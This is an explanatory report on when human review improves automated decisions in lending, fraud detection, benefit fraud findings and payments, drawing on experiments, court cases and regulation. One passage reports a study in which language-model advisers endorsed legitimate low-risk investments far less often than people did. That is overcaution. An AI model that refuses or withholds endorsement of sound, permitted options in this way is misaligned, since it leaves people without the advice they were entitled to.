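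The gap was larger for complex applications and where underwriters had a reason to get around the lender's rules. The lender required special approval and a higher interest rate when a risky borrower wanted more than 125% of the car's value. Human underwriters were competing with other lenders for the loans, so they had an incentive to keep risky borrowers' loans just below that limit. Among loans just below it, the default rate after three years was eight percentage points lower for those from the automated system than for those from human underwriters.

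These figures cover only loans that were made, so the machine and the underwriters may have accepted different kinds of borrower. That probably explains little of the gap, since adjusting for credit score, loan size and other details only reduces it from 2.7 to 2.4 points. A bigger limitation is that the underwriters worked without the machine's advice. The experiment shows that automation beat these underwriters working alone, but it doesn't show whether they would have improved its decisions by correcting them.

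*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) studied 27 bankers at a large German savings bank who had the final say on investment advice. Each banker assessed ten personal loans and advised whether a customer should invest in them. The bankers made a first judgment on their own, then saw an AI's risk assessment and could revise their judgment. Their final advice differed from the AI's in 30% of cases. It was three percentage points less accurate than the AI's advice, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.23).

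The bankers disagreed with the AI in 30% of cases, and accuracy fell by three points. Because only two recommendations were possible, one side was right in every disagreement, so the bankers were right in roughly 45% of them, about as often as a coin toss. This is what one would expect of people with nothing to add, since they saw the same seven facts about each loan as the AI and could not speak to the borrower. The sample was also small, and the results are compatible with anything from a loss of about eight points of accuracy to a gain of two.

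The bankers' involvement had more effect on the customers. In the second part of the study, 130 customers made their own investment decisions before and after receiving advice. They were 15.5 percentage points more likely to follow the advice if they believed it came from a banker working with an AI than if they believed it came from the AI alone. A follow-up experiment suggested that the reason was emotional trust, not a belief that the advice was more accurate. Following the advice more often helped these customers because most of it was good. But a bank could also make poor advice more persuasive by having a person sign off on it, so customers' confidence in human review is not evidence that the review works.

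### When screeners caught the wrong scores

The best evidence in favour of human override comes from a software fault in a child-welfare tool used by Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The county introduced the tool in 2016 to help hotline staff decide which calls to investigate. It combined hundreds of administrative records into a score from 1 to 20. For the riskiest cases, the screen said that investigation was mandatory, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to decide otherwise. The county later discovered that some of the inputs had been wrong, often because the database returned zeros, so staff had seen miscalculated scores.

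De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with staff decisions. Staff investigated 66% of all cases labelled mandatory but only 57% of those given that label in error. The difference was larger when the displayed score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the others.

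Investigators' later findings support these choices. Among investigated cases in the same range of displayed scores, more than half of the families with underestimated scores went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others. Staff were worse at noticing overestimates, and did so clearly only at the very top of the scale. They also investigated most of the cases mistakenly labelled mandatory, though many of those errors were small and the families may have needed attention anyway.

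De-Arteaga and colleagues think that access to the original information mattered. Staff heard the call and could open the county's records, where a family's history was correct even if the tool had read it as zero. They had also learned to do the job before the tool existed. People who start after a system arrives may not have the same ability. A bank that shows its analysts only the score and a summary would leave them no way to check the score.

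This is consistent with the bail results. A "wrong" score in Allegheny County was one calculated from bad data, which a person could discover by looking at better data. The bail algorithm's data were mostly correct, and judges were trying to improve on its forecast. The hotline study can't show whether staff were right to overrule correctly calculated scores. If they overruled those badly, the county could have lost more from doing so than it gained from catching the faulty scores.

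People do not always notice bad advice. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations.

### Results across hundreds of experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the analysis mostly covers people who could override the AI.

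Combinations of humans and AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better on its own (g = −0.23). Hedges' g is the gap between two averages divided by the usual spread of individual results. A company that reports only the comparison with people alone can claim that AI helps its human reviewers, even if the AI would have done better without them.

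The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's alone (g = −0.54). One research team's experiments show both patterns, with the same screen and an AI of the same accuracy:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
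| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. Someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has little basis for deciding which of the AI's answers to reject.

In the tuberculosis tests described earlier, radiologists who were worse than the AI overall could still improve on it, but the CoDoC system chose which cases they decided. Most people in the 106 experiments had to work out for themselves when to disagree with the AI. Only three experiments divided the work between people and AI in advance. Their average result was positive, but three are too few to support a conclusion.

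In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI. They plan to keep adding new experiments, and by October 2026 the collection covered 420 papers. Human-AI combinations again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.35). Dividing the work between the person and the AI was associated with better results on both comparisons.

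The second comparison uses only 171 of the 1,955 measured effects, because most experiments did not test the AI alone. The researchers checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage. They also excluded simple predictive models, so the earlier analysis is more relevant to a bank's fraud score and the newer one to language models that investigate alerts. Results in both analyses varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor forecast for any particular team.

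### When an override is likely to help

An override is most likely to be right when the person has checked a relevant fact that the model lacked or got wrong. For example, a fraud score might treat a regular customer as new because two accounts were never linked, and an analyst who finds the old orders has a good reason to disagree. But an analyst who sees the same data as the model and finds the order vaguely suspicious is in the same position as the German bankers and will probably do no better.

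People need more than extra information to improve a decision, as the low-skill judges showed. They also have to know how much that information matters and be free of pressures that push the decision in one direction. A merchant can reduce some of these pressures by not rewarding analysts for the number of orders they approve and by not assigning complicated cases near the end of a shift.

Fraud analysts may have more room to improve on their model than bail judges do. Judges could overrule the algorithm on any defendant, including those for whom its ranking worked well. Analysts mostly see orders from a narrow band of scores, where the model may rank orders poorly. In the experiment with three fraud analysts, those who saw the score approved about 82% of orders in the band. About 9% of the approved orders were fraudulent, compared with 15% of the whole band, so the analysts did much better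 than chance. To find out whether they also did better than the model, the merchant would need the fraud rate among the lowest-scoring 82% of orders in the band.

The merchant can get that figure from the random assignments and trial approvals described earlier. It can then compare each analyst with the score at the same approval rate, ideally by money lost as well as the number of frauds. With 1,000 approved orders and a fraud rate of 9%, the standard error is about 0.9 percentage points, so a difference as large as the average for the bail judges would probably show up. Detecting smaller differences would take several thousand orders.

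The merchant could then give analysts who beat the score more freedom to override it. The others could still override it when they have a specific new fact, such as a confirmed phone call, but should otherwise follow the score. Angelova and colleagues similarly conclude that no single policy on discretion suits everyone, because the best judges improve on the algorithm when they override it, while most of their colleagues do worse than the algorithm.

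## When the customer or the accused person contests the decision

A cardholder knows whether they placed an order, and someone accused of benefit fraud knows why they filled in a form as they did. Their answers can overturn the system's decision if the organisation can receive and act on them. Some answers deserve less weight, because a thief can answer in the customer's place or a scammer can tell the customer what to say.

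### "Yes, it was me"

When a card payment looks suspicious, the bank can stop it and send a message to the customer's phone with the name of the shop and the amount. If the customer replies "yes", the bank lifts the block and the payment goes through, sometimes on a second attempt. If the customer replies "no", the bank usually cancels the card and issues a new one. The exchange takes a few seconds and doesn't require an analyst.

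A "yes" proves only that somebody with access to the phone approved the payment. Its value as evidence depends on how often the bank would get the same reply to a fraudulent payment:

odds of fraud after "yes" = odds before × P("yes" | fraud) / P("yes" | honest)

Suppose a payment has a 15% risk of fraud and 90% of honest customers would reply "yes" when asked to confirm it. If thieves can produce a "yes" in 5% of frauds, a "yes" cuts the risk to about 1%. If they can do so in half of frauds, the risk falls only to about 9%, and at the illustrative costs used earlier the payment would still be worth reviewing.

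Thieves can get that reply by persuading a mobile operator to move the customer's number to a new SIM card, infecting the phone with software that reads texts, or logging in to the account and changing the contact number before spending anything. They can also phone the customer, pretend to be the bank and ask for the code that has just arrived.

Approval inside a banking app is harder to steal than a code sent by text, because it needs the registered device and usually a fingerprint or PIN. EU rules tie the approval of an online payment to its amount and recipient, so a thief can't use a code issued for a €20 purchase to approve one for €2,000. A bank should also check whether the customer's phone number, SIM card or device changed in the past few days, and if so, contact the customer some other way.

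Customers can also wrongly deny a transaction because they forgot the purchase, don't recognise the shop's billing name or don't know that a relative used the card.

### Customers who insist on paying a fraudster

Customers will also confirm a fraudulent payment if a scammer has convinced them that they are investing in a fund or moving their savings to a safe account. If these customers reply "yes" as often as customers making legitimate payments do, the two probabilities in the formula cancel out, and a 15% risk of fraud is still 15% after the reply.

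PYMNTS's *Authorized Fraud Puts Bank Intervention to the Test* (2026) explains that authorized fraud passes the usual checks because the customer has the right password, confirms the transaction and may come to the branch in person. The article describes a $390,000 lawsuit alleging that employees of PNC, a US bank, missed warning signs during two transactions on consecutive days.

The bank therefore has to ask questions that a scam victim would answer differently from other customers, such as how they first heard of the investment or whether anyone has told them what to say to the bank. A hold helps because it gives the customer time away from the scammer. UK banks told Frontier Economics, for its *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), that specialist staff often had to speak to customers directly to get them to reconsider, which the banks call "breaking the spell".

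It is hard to tell how much warnings achieve by themselves. One payment firm told Frontier Economics that, after it introduced clearer warnings, its losses were around 50% lower than it had forecast. But it had also introduced new machine-learning models, holds on riskier payments and closer monitoring of incoming money, and the 50% figure depends on how accurate its forecast was.

### Who keeps warning an enthusiastic investor?

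A warning can fail because the adviser gives in when the customer objects. *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (Powdthavee, 2026) compared how seven language models and 1,201 US adults advised an investor who wanted to go ahead with an investment. The human advisers were members of the public recruited online, not professionals. Each adviser assessed one of 12 investments, which ranged from ordinary index funds to obvious frauds, such as a fund promising 40% a year with no volatility. Advisers who gave a warning then received further messages from the investor, who might claim to have done the research or to have already committed to the investment.

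None of the models endorsed a fraudulent investment in their first reply, while 13–14% of the human advisers did. Under pressure, between 15.7% and 25.5% of the human advisers dropped their warning, depending on the type of fraud and how the investor had first asked. For the models, the range was 0% to 7.9%. The models did not give weaker warnings to investors who started out enthusiastic than to those who asked neutrally.

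The gap under pressure is probably smaller than these figures suggest. People reported whether they were still warning the investor, whereas another language model judged the AI advisers' replies. That model also judged the people's replies, and it classified 4.1–12.3% of the people facing an enthusiastic investor as having dropped the warning. It could not rate nearly 29% of the people's second replies, mostly because they were off topic, were too short or gave no assessment.

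GPT-4o mini's warnings weakened by an average of 2.3 points on a five-point scale after the first pushback, while warnings from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash became slightly stronger. These are older models, so a bank would have to test the one it plans to use.

The models' caution led them to endorse the legitimate low-risk funds only 44% of the time, compared with 78% for people. An adviser that recommended nothing would never endorse a fraud, but customers would soon learn to ignore its advice. The experiment also measured only whether advisers kept warning customers, and a real victim might go ahead anyway. For a bank, these results are a reason to let software consistently give the first warning, and to have someone who can hold the payment take over if the customer persists.

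### How UK banks share the loss

Since October 2024, UK payment firms have had to reimburse most victims of authorised push payment (APP) scams, in which a fraudster tricks a consumer into sending a bank transfer. The sending and receiving firms split the cost equally, so a victim who loses £10,000 gets back at least £9,900, with each firm paying about £4,950. This gives the receiving firm a reason to look for accounts that criminals use to collect money, even though the victim isn't its customer.

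Firms must reimburse up to £85,000 per claim, but they can deduct up to £100. According to Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud*, they can't make this deduction if the customer is vulnerable, and they can reject a claim if they have evidence that the customer took part in the fraud or was particularly careless. The scheme excludes card payments, international transfers and cryptocurrency transactions.

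Customers are supposed to pay attention to warnings, but banks rarely avoid reimbursing them on the grounds that they ignored one. PSR (2026), the UK's payments regulator, reports that firms rejected 3% of claims over the first 18 months of the reimbursement scheme because the customer had not taken enough care. Nearly a third of the roughly 438,000 claims fell outside the scheme, for instance because they were disputes with a seller. Firms returned 88% of the money lost in the claims that qualified.

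Frontier Economics gives a lower reimbursement rate of 65%, partly because its figure includes losses that the scheme doesn't cover. The rate was 54% before the policy. Rates at individual firms ranged from 21% to 94%, though some of that variation came from how firms recorded the data.

The value of these scams was about 21% lower after the rules took effect than in 2023, or roughly £73 million a year. Firms spent an extra £44–56 million a year on prevention and administration. Fraud fell most at the firms where it had been highest, which Frontier Economics takes as a sign that the policy worked. But firms with unusually high rates would tend to improve anyway, and there was no comparison group because the policy applied to the whole market at once. Some fraud may also have moved to payments outside the scheme. The evidence that banks added controls because they now had to pay is more direct,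 since several said so in interviews.

Critics of mandatory refunds worry that customers will become careless, but the regulator has so far found no sign of this. Only 24% of consumers knew about the policy, so it could hardly have changed most people's behaviour. The rules may still change because the regulator planned to open a formal consultation in December 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by 73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026).

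### Payments started by an AI agent

If a customer asks an AI agent to buy headphones, the question "Was this you?" no longer has a simple answer, because the customer may have wanted headphones but not that pair at that price. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025, deals with this by having the customer sign a digital record of what they approve. A customer who is present signs the final basket and its price. A customer who wants the agent to buy later signs an instruction with limits and an expiry time, and can require the agent to confirm the final basket with them.

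If the agent then pays $130 when the limit was $100, the record supports the customer's complaint. But it doesn't help a customer whom a scammer persuaded to sign. Cancelling is easy only until the agent buys something. After that, the customer must rely on the shop's refund policy or dispute the payment.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Customers in these examples at least know about the payment. Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency accused tens of thousands of people of fraud, many of whom found out only when it began taking their money. It used a system called MiDAS, which ran on fixed rules and did not learn from data. In U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, the judge describes it as "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". The whole process could run without a person:

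1. MiDAS compared what claimants had reported with employers' wage records and flagged any discrepancy. It could create discrepancies itself by spreading a quarter's earnings evenly over every week, as the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan explained in an earlier opinion. Someone who had truthfully reported no income in some weeks then appeared to have hidden it.
2. It sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, with ten days to reply online or 14 by post.
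3. If the claimant didn't reply in time or chose certain answers, it recorded intentional fraud. It had no means of assessing intent.
4. It sent notices demanding the benefits back, plus a penalty of two to four times the amount.
5. If the claimant didn't appeal within 30 days, it demanded payment, then intercepted tax refunds. If that wasn't enough, the agency took part of the person's wages.

Staff could carry out most of these steps, but they followed the same rules. Even the records of who had decided were unreliable. An agency witness testified that an examiner had decided the case of Kristen Mendyk, one of the plaintiffs, but the log showed the decisions as automatic, with several steps completed within seconds between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

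A consulting firm, CSG, had advised the agency to have the software only recommend decisions and an examiner review them. An examiner who disagreed would have needed a manager's approval. CSG also advised the agency to make clear on the questionnaire that it concerned fraud. The agency's new form did not say this, and did not warn claimants that failing to respond would count against them.

### How many accusations were wrong

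The agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and later reviewed those from the previous two years. While the review was under way, Associated Press (2017) reported a 93% error rate for automated cases. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final figures. The agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone, and 44% of another 22,589 that the computer had started and an investigator had then handled. In total, it reversed about 44,000 fraud findings.

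Most of these people had received money they weren't entitled to, but had not intended to deceive anyone. So the computer often identified a real overpayment but wrongly labeled it fraud, which triggered the penalty. The error rate was lower when investigators were involved, which suggests that human involvement helped, though investigators may have received different kinds of cases. An error rate of 44% is still very high, and shows how little protection reviewers offer when they have to apply the same faulty rules.

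People had settled 4,955 cases through appeals and had never appealed another 62,784, so only about 7% of the findings went through the process meant to correct them. About 70% of the uncontested findings were wrong, but an official looking at the number of appeals could have concluded that the system was accurate.

Problems with the notices explain much of this. The agency posted some only to online accounts that people had stopped using after their benefits ended, and sent others to old addresses. Patti Jo Cahoo, another plaintiff, had chosen email alerts and admitted deleting the agency's messages because she was no longer claiming benefits. The agency billed her for $7,095 in benefits and a $28,380 penalty. The notices also didn't explain why the agency thought a mistake was intentional, or mention that people could appeal late if they had a good reason.

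Objecting on time did not necessarily help either. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) describes how the agency told Grant Bauserman in December 2014 that he owed $19,910. He appealed online before the deadline, but the hearings office sent the case back to the agency, which seized his tax refund the following June. In September 2015, after finally reviewing the information he had sent, the agency found that he had been entitled to his benefits, and it later returned the money. The backlog of appeals peaked at more than 26,000 cases, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016).

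### Correction and compensation

*Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) describes a settlement that confirmed several reforms. Trained staff had to review every potential fraud case, and the agency sent notices of fraud findings by post as well as email and did not collect money while an appeal was pending. It also refunded more than $20.8 million after its review. Michigan later banned fraud findings based only on discrepancies identified by a computer.

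Refunds did not compensate people for everything that had happened in the meantime, and Bauserman's class action took much longer. In 2022 the state's Supreme Court ruled that people could seek damages for this kind of violation of the state constitution. The state then agreed to pay $20 million, but an earlier ruling had limited the case to people from whom the state first took money on or after 9 March 2015, as State of Michigan (2022) explains. Bridge Michigan reports that a judge gave final approval in January 2024, more than eight years after Bauserman sued. About 3,200 people shared the settlement, compared with nearly 50,000 covered by the agency's review. The average share was $6,250 before legal fees.

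### Rights to contest an automated decision

In the EU, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Refusing one order for headphones probably isn't serious enough, but freezing someone's only bank account could well be. An organisation may make decisions restricted by the article only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. If the basis is a contract or consent, the person has the right to have a human intervene, to give their side and to contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must provide suitable safeguards. Article 14 of the AI Act gives the power to override to the system's overseers, not to the person affected.

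An organisation can't necessarily avoid Article 22 by having an employee make the final decision. In a December 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to grant a loan. The same reasoning could apply to a company that sells fraud scores if banks almost always follow them. Records of how often analysts overrule the scores, and why, would be useful evidence in such a dispute.

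In February 2025, in a case about the credit-reporting company Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court also ruled that people have a right to an explanation, in terms they can understand, of how the system used their data to reach the result. A copy of the algorithm isn't enough. Both rulings stand, though in November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to make automated decisions easier to justify under a contract. The change will take effect only if the European Parliament and the Council adopt it.

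The UK has already replaced its version of Article 22 with looser rules under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, with effect from 5 February 2026. Organisations can now make most significant decisions automatically without meeting one of the three exceptions, though strict limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about the decision and let them comment, contest it and get human intervention. The law counts a decision as automated unless a person was meaningfully involved, so an employee just clicking "confirm" shouldn't be enough. This shifts the protection from preventing automated decisions to correcting them, so the quality of the appeal matters more.

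### US rules for disputed payments

US rules on electronic payments are more specific about how a bank must handle a dispute. Benton (2025) describes them in *Error Resolution Procedures Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E*. The customer has 60 days from the statement on which the error first appears to report it, and can do so by phone. The bank must start investigating promptly and can't wait for a police report. If the bank claims that the customer authorised the payment, it has to prove that.

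The bank normally has ten business days to finish its investigation. It can take up to 45 calendar days (90 for some payments, including debit-card purchases in shops), but generally only if it first puts the disputed money back in the account, though it can sometimes hold back up to $50. If it then rejects the claim, it must explain why in writing and tell the customer that they can ask for the documents it relied on. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Error Resolution Under Regulation E* reports that examiners have found some banks returning the money late or not at all.

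These rules are in force, but they cover a narrower range of problems than the UK scheme. They protect customers against unauthorised payments, which generally don't include transfers that a scammer talked the customer into making. A bank's refusal of an honest payment is not on their list of errors. As of May 2026, a federal appeals court had yet to decide whether the rules cover any part of an online wire transfer, according to Cozen O'Connor's *Second Circuit Decision Pending on Whether Reg E Applies* (2026). Venable (2026) reports that the consumer regulator plans to revise the rules for prepaid accounts after losing a court case over disclosures.

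### What makes an appeal effective

A person can't appeal a decision unless the notice reaches them. Michigan treated a failure to reply as an admission, though often the message had gone to the wrong place. If a letter comes back undelivered or nobody has logged in to an account for months, the organisation should try another channel before it treats the case as uncontested.

The notice also has to give reasons that the person can answer. Someone told "your employer reported wages for the week of 5 April" can send a payslip, while someone told only "we suspect fraud" can do little more than deny it. A bank has to be more careful, because fraudsters can also learn from detailed reasons what to avoid. It can usually name the payment and the disputed fact without revealing how it weighted each signal.

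The reviewer needs the authority to reverse the decision and to depart from the rule that produced it. In the year to September 2016, judges reversed or changed the Michigan agency's decision in 41% of the cases that reached them. The agency noted that people often brought new facts to these hearings. A customer-service agent who can only read the original decision back to the caller lacks both the facts and the authority to correct it.

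A deadline works best when missing it costs the organisation more than the customer. The US rule does this by making a bank that misses the deadline return the money while it finishes investigating. Michigan originally did the opposite and could collect from people before hearing their appeals. Returning money early is risky because some customers falsely claim fraud, but the bank can take the money back if it rejects the claim. If a bank freezes an account, it could release enough for rent and food while it investigates.

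A person who wins should also get back what they lost, including access to the account and a record free of the accusation. Some losses can't be undone by then. Cahoo had already gone through bankruptcy when the agency reconsidered her case in February 2017.

Even a good appeal process corrects only the decisions that people contest. An organisation should therefore have someone re-examine a random sample of the rest. In Michigan, checking 100 of the uncontested fraud findings would have turned up about 70 wrong ones.

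## Turning corrections into reliable training data

When an analyst refuses an order that the model rated as fairly safe, the override records only the analyst's opinion of the order. A chargeback, which returns a card payment after the cardholder disputes it, is closer to an outcome because the cardholder should know whether they placed the order. If a database labels both simply as "fraud", the next model trained on it will learn the analysts' mistakes as well as the patterns of actual fraud.

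### Where labels come from

A label is the answer attached to a training example, here "fraud" or "legitimate". Merchants and banks get labels from four main sources.

| Source | Usual delay | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's decision | Minutes to days | Misses well-hidden fraud and refuses honest orders |
| Customer's reply to a message | Seconds, if they reply | May come from a thief, a scam victim or someone who forgot the purchase |
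| Chargeback | Often about a month | Misses fraud that the cardholder never noticed and includes some genuine purchases |
| Appeal | Days to months | Corrects only the decisions that people contest |

*A Survey of Online Card Payment Fraud Detection using Data Mining-based Methods* (2020) puts the delay before a chargeback at nearly a month and notes that some chargebacks are unrelated to fraud. In *The past, present, and future of AI, with Stripe*, McKenzie discusses customers who forget a purchase or don't recognise the shop's name, as well as people who knowingly dispute a purchase they received to get their money back. The industry calls all these cases friendly fraud.

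If the merchant contests a chargeback, an employee of the card issuer decides who is right. According to McKenzie, this is a junior employee who makes at least a hundred of these decisions in an eight-hour day, or one every five minutes. Some issuers have a business policy of siding with their own customers. A merchant that loses a dispute therefore can't be sure that the payment was fraudulent.

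The label "legitimate" usually means only that nobody has complained yet. Tittelfitz (2023), in *FPR Estimation for Fraud Detection in the Presence of Class-Conditional Label Noise*, which draws on fraud prevention at Amazon's cloud business, reports that fraud is mislabelled as legitimate more often than the reverse, since wrongly accused customers can appeal. *Corporate Fraud Detection in Rich-yet-Noisy Financial Graph* (2025) found that regulators took up to 16 years to declare a company's fraud, so it treats a "non-fraud" label as reliable only after eight years. A merchant that waited that long would be training its model on outdated fraud patterns.

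Late labels also make a good model look worse than it is. Suppose there are 99,000 honest accounts and 1,000 fraudulent ones, and 300 of the frauds are still labeled legitimate because nobody has detected them. If a new model flags 0.5% of the honest accounts and 80% of the undetected frauds, its false positive rate will appear to be 0.74%. The team might then raise the threshold unnecessarily and let more fraud through. In Tittelfitz's experiments, such labels exaggerated the false positive rate by up to 190%. In *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026), researchers checked 20 apparent false alarms and found that the platform had since deactivated all 20 accounts, with case notes that pointed to payment fraud.

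Tittelfitz proves that relabeling "legitimate" accounts with very high scores as fraud makes the false positive rate look too low if the team scores them with the same model it is testing and relabels just enough to match the true number of frauds. The honest customers with the highest scores are then labeled as frauds, so they no longer count as false positives. Training several small models on separate slices of the data and letting them vote on which labels to change worked better, because their errors overlap less with those of the model under test.

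### When most "fraud" labels are wrong

Suppose analysts review 1,000 payments, 15% of them fraudulent, and perform as the three analysts in the fraud experiment did when they could see the score. They would catch 49.3% of the frauds and wrongly decline 12% of the legitimate payments.

| | Fraudulent | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts decline | 74 | 102 | 176 |
| Analysts approve | 76 | 748 | 824 |

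If engineers store the 176 refusals as fraud, 58% of those labels will be wrong. (This calculation leaves out escalations, which were about 2% of the orders in the experiment.) Checking the totals wouldn't reveal the problem, because the resulting fraud rate of 17.6% looks close to the true 15%.

Chargebacks will correct many of the errors among the approved payments, but they make the overall fraud count less accurate. If cardholders dispute all 76 missed frauds, the database will contain 252 orders labeled as fraud, 102 of them honest, and the fraud rate will appear to be 25%. The online merchant in the experiment should refuse an order when the risk of fraud exceeds about 21%, so a model trained on these labels would lead it to refuse an average order in the review band, which it should approve.

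Automatic refusals are also unreliable as fraud labels. Stripe's *How we built it* says that about one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent and that the company's system wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments. A million payments would therefore include roughly 1,000 frauds and 1,000 wrongly blocked legitimate payments. Even if the system caught every fraud, about half of the payments it blocked would be legitimate.

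Leaving out the refusals would remove the wrong labels, but also the 74 frauds that the analysts caught. A better option is to count each refusal as 42% of a fraud and 58% of a legitimate payment, which most training software allows. This gets the average right, but the merchant has to know how often its analysts are wrong, which it can't learn from the refusals themselves.

Even if reviewers made no mistakes, their decisions would be incomplete training data, because the payments they review are not typical. A model trained only on those reviews would have few examples of the ordinary payments it mostly processes, and no outcomes for declined payments (the selective labels problem).

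### A hundred investigations a day

Carcillo and colleagues tested which payments a company should investigate to both catch fraud now and improve its model. They replayed 60 days of real card payments from the payment company Worldline, with about 200,000 payments a day, of which about 0.2% were fraudulent. Each day, the program ranked the new payments by risk, selected 100 to investigate, added their labels to the training data and retrained the model.

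The baseline was to investigate the 100 riskiest payments. The alternatives replaced five of these with more exploratory choices, added 1,000 payments that nobody had investigated and labelled them all legitimate, or did both. The researchers ran each strategy 20 times and compared them mainly on precision, the share of the 100 top-ranked payments that were fraudulent.

| Investigated each day | Added without investigation | Precision compared with the baseline |
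|---|---|---|
| 95 riskiest, 5 random | None | Significantly worse |
| 95 riskiest, 5 chosen by an outlier detector | None | Significantly worse |
| 95 riskiest, 5 with scores near 0.5 | None | No improvement |
| 100 riskiest | 1,000 random payments | 5.84% better |
| 95 riskiest, 5 with scores near 0.5 | 1,000 random payments | 5.15% better |

Random investigations probably failed because fraud is so rare. At a rate of 0.2%, investigating five random payments a day would uncover one fraud every 100 days, which is longer than the whole experiment. Investigating five more of the riskiest payments each day would uncover far more fraud.

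Labelling 1,000 random payments a day as legitimate adds only about two wrong labels and gives the model examples of ordinary payments. The legitimate payments that investigators check all look suspicious, so a model trained on those alone gets a distorted picture of normal customers.

Two further tests support this explanation. Adding new random payments worked better than duplicating existing honest ones or creating artificial ones from them, so the benefit did not come just from having more examples. Discarding some or all of the suspicious-looking payments that investigators had cleared also made the results worse, so training apparently requires both kinds of honest payment. Adding 2% of each day's payments, or about 4,000, gave the highest precision. Beyond that, the growing imbalance between honest and fraudulent examples seems to have outweighed the benefit.

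The researchers also tried to detect fraudulent cards rather than individual payments. In this test, random additions improved precision by 3.21%. The model combined two classifiers, one trained on recent investigations and the other on older payments whose labels had settled. Training them separately is a sensible way to use quick opinions without mixing them with slower but better evidence.

The replay assumed that investigators always reached the recorded answer, so the gains could be smaller with real investigators. Sixty days may also be too short for the benefits of exploration to appear, since its main purpose is to find kinds of fraud that the model currently misses. And the method can't fill the gap left by refused payments, because assuming that a payment is honest is almost always right for a random payment but would often be wrong for a refused one.

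### Letting some refusals through

The most direct way to find out how many refused payments were legitimate is to approve a random sample of them. Suppose a system would refuse 10,000 payments, but the merchant lets a random 500 through and 300 of them prove fraudulent. Each approved payment represents 20 of the original 10,000, so the merchant can estimate that 6,000 were fraudulent and that about 40% of the refusals were mistakes. The margin of error is about plus or minus four percentage points.

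In the 2018 talk *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Manapat explains how Stripe used this idea. When a model blocks payments, it also removes them from the data used to train the next model. Manapat describes a model that did much worse than the previous year's, although the engineers had used the same method, features and amount of data. This happened mainly because the earlier model had been blocking the most obvious frauds, so the new one had few examples of them to learn from. Fraudsters had also adapted, but not enough to explain such a large drop.

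Releasing some payments also shows what share of all fraud the system catches. In one of Manapat's invented examples, a system scores a million payments and would block 100,000. It lets 5,000 of those through, and 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent, which implies about 80,000 frauds among the 100,000. If another 10,000 frauds got through with low scores, the system catches 80,000 of 90,000 frauds, or 89%.

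Releasing every refused payment with the same probability is wasteful, because a payment with the highest possible score is almost certainly fraudulent. Manapat recommends releasing many payments just above the threshold and very few at the top of the scale, perhaps one in 1,000 or one in 10,000. Each released payment then gets a weight:

weight = 1 / probability of release

A payment with a 20% chance of release counts five times, and an ordinary approved payment counts once. Engineers use these weights to measure the model's errors and to train the next model. They can also test other thresholds on the same data. Suppose the system releases two payments, an honest one with a weight of 4 and a higher-scoring fraud with a weight of 5. At the current threshold, an estimated five in nine refusals are right. With a threshold between the two scores, all the refusals in this tiny sample would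 be right, and the merchant can work this out without trying the new threshold on customers.

The weights work only if the system records each payment's probability of release and never sets it to zero. Very small probabilities also make the estimates unstable, because a payment released with a chance of one in 10,000 counts as 10,000 payments. Manapat found that a single such payment could make the estimates jump when it entered or left Stripe's 90-day measurement window. Tax and colleagues note that removing bias from training data almost always makes a model's predictions more variable, so a merchant with few payments may be better off accepting a little bias.

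The system should also make one random choice for a whole checkout session, not a new one for each attempt. Manapat's reason is that repeated attempts by the same person are not independent evidence. A single choice is also more secure. If each attempt had a separate 5% chance of release, a thief who tried 14 times would have a better than even chance of getting through.

The talk's numbers are illustrative and may not match Stripe's actual settings. In *Train, Evaluate, Repeat*, another talk about Stripe's system, Senthil Nathan also lists this kind of evaluation among the major problems the company had to solve, along with defining fraud in a way that works for all merchants. ByteByteGo's *How Stripe Detects Fraudulent Transactions Within 100 ms* says Stripe has since developed proprietary techniques for estimating what would have happened to blocked payments.

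### What the evidence costs, and who pays

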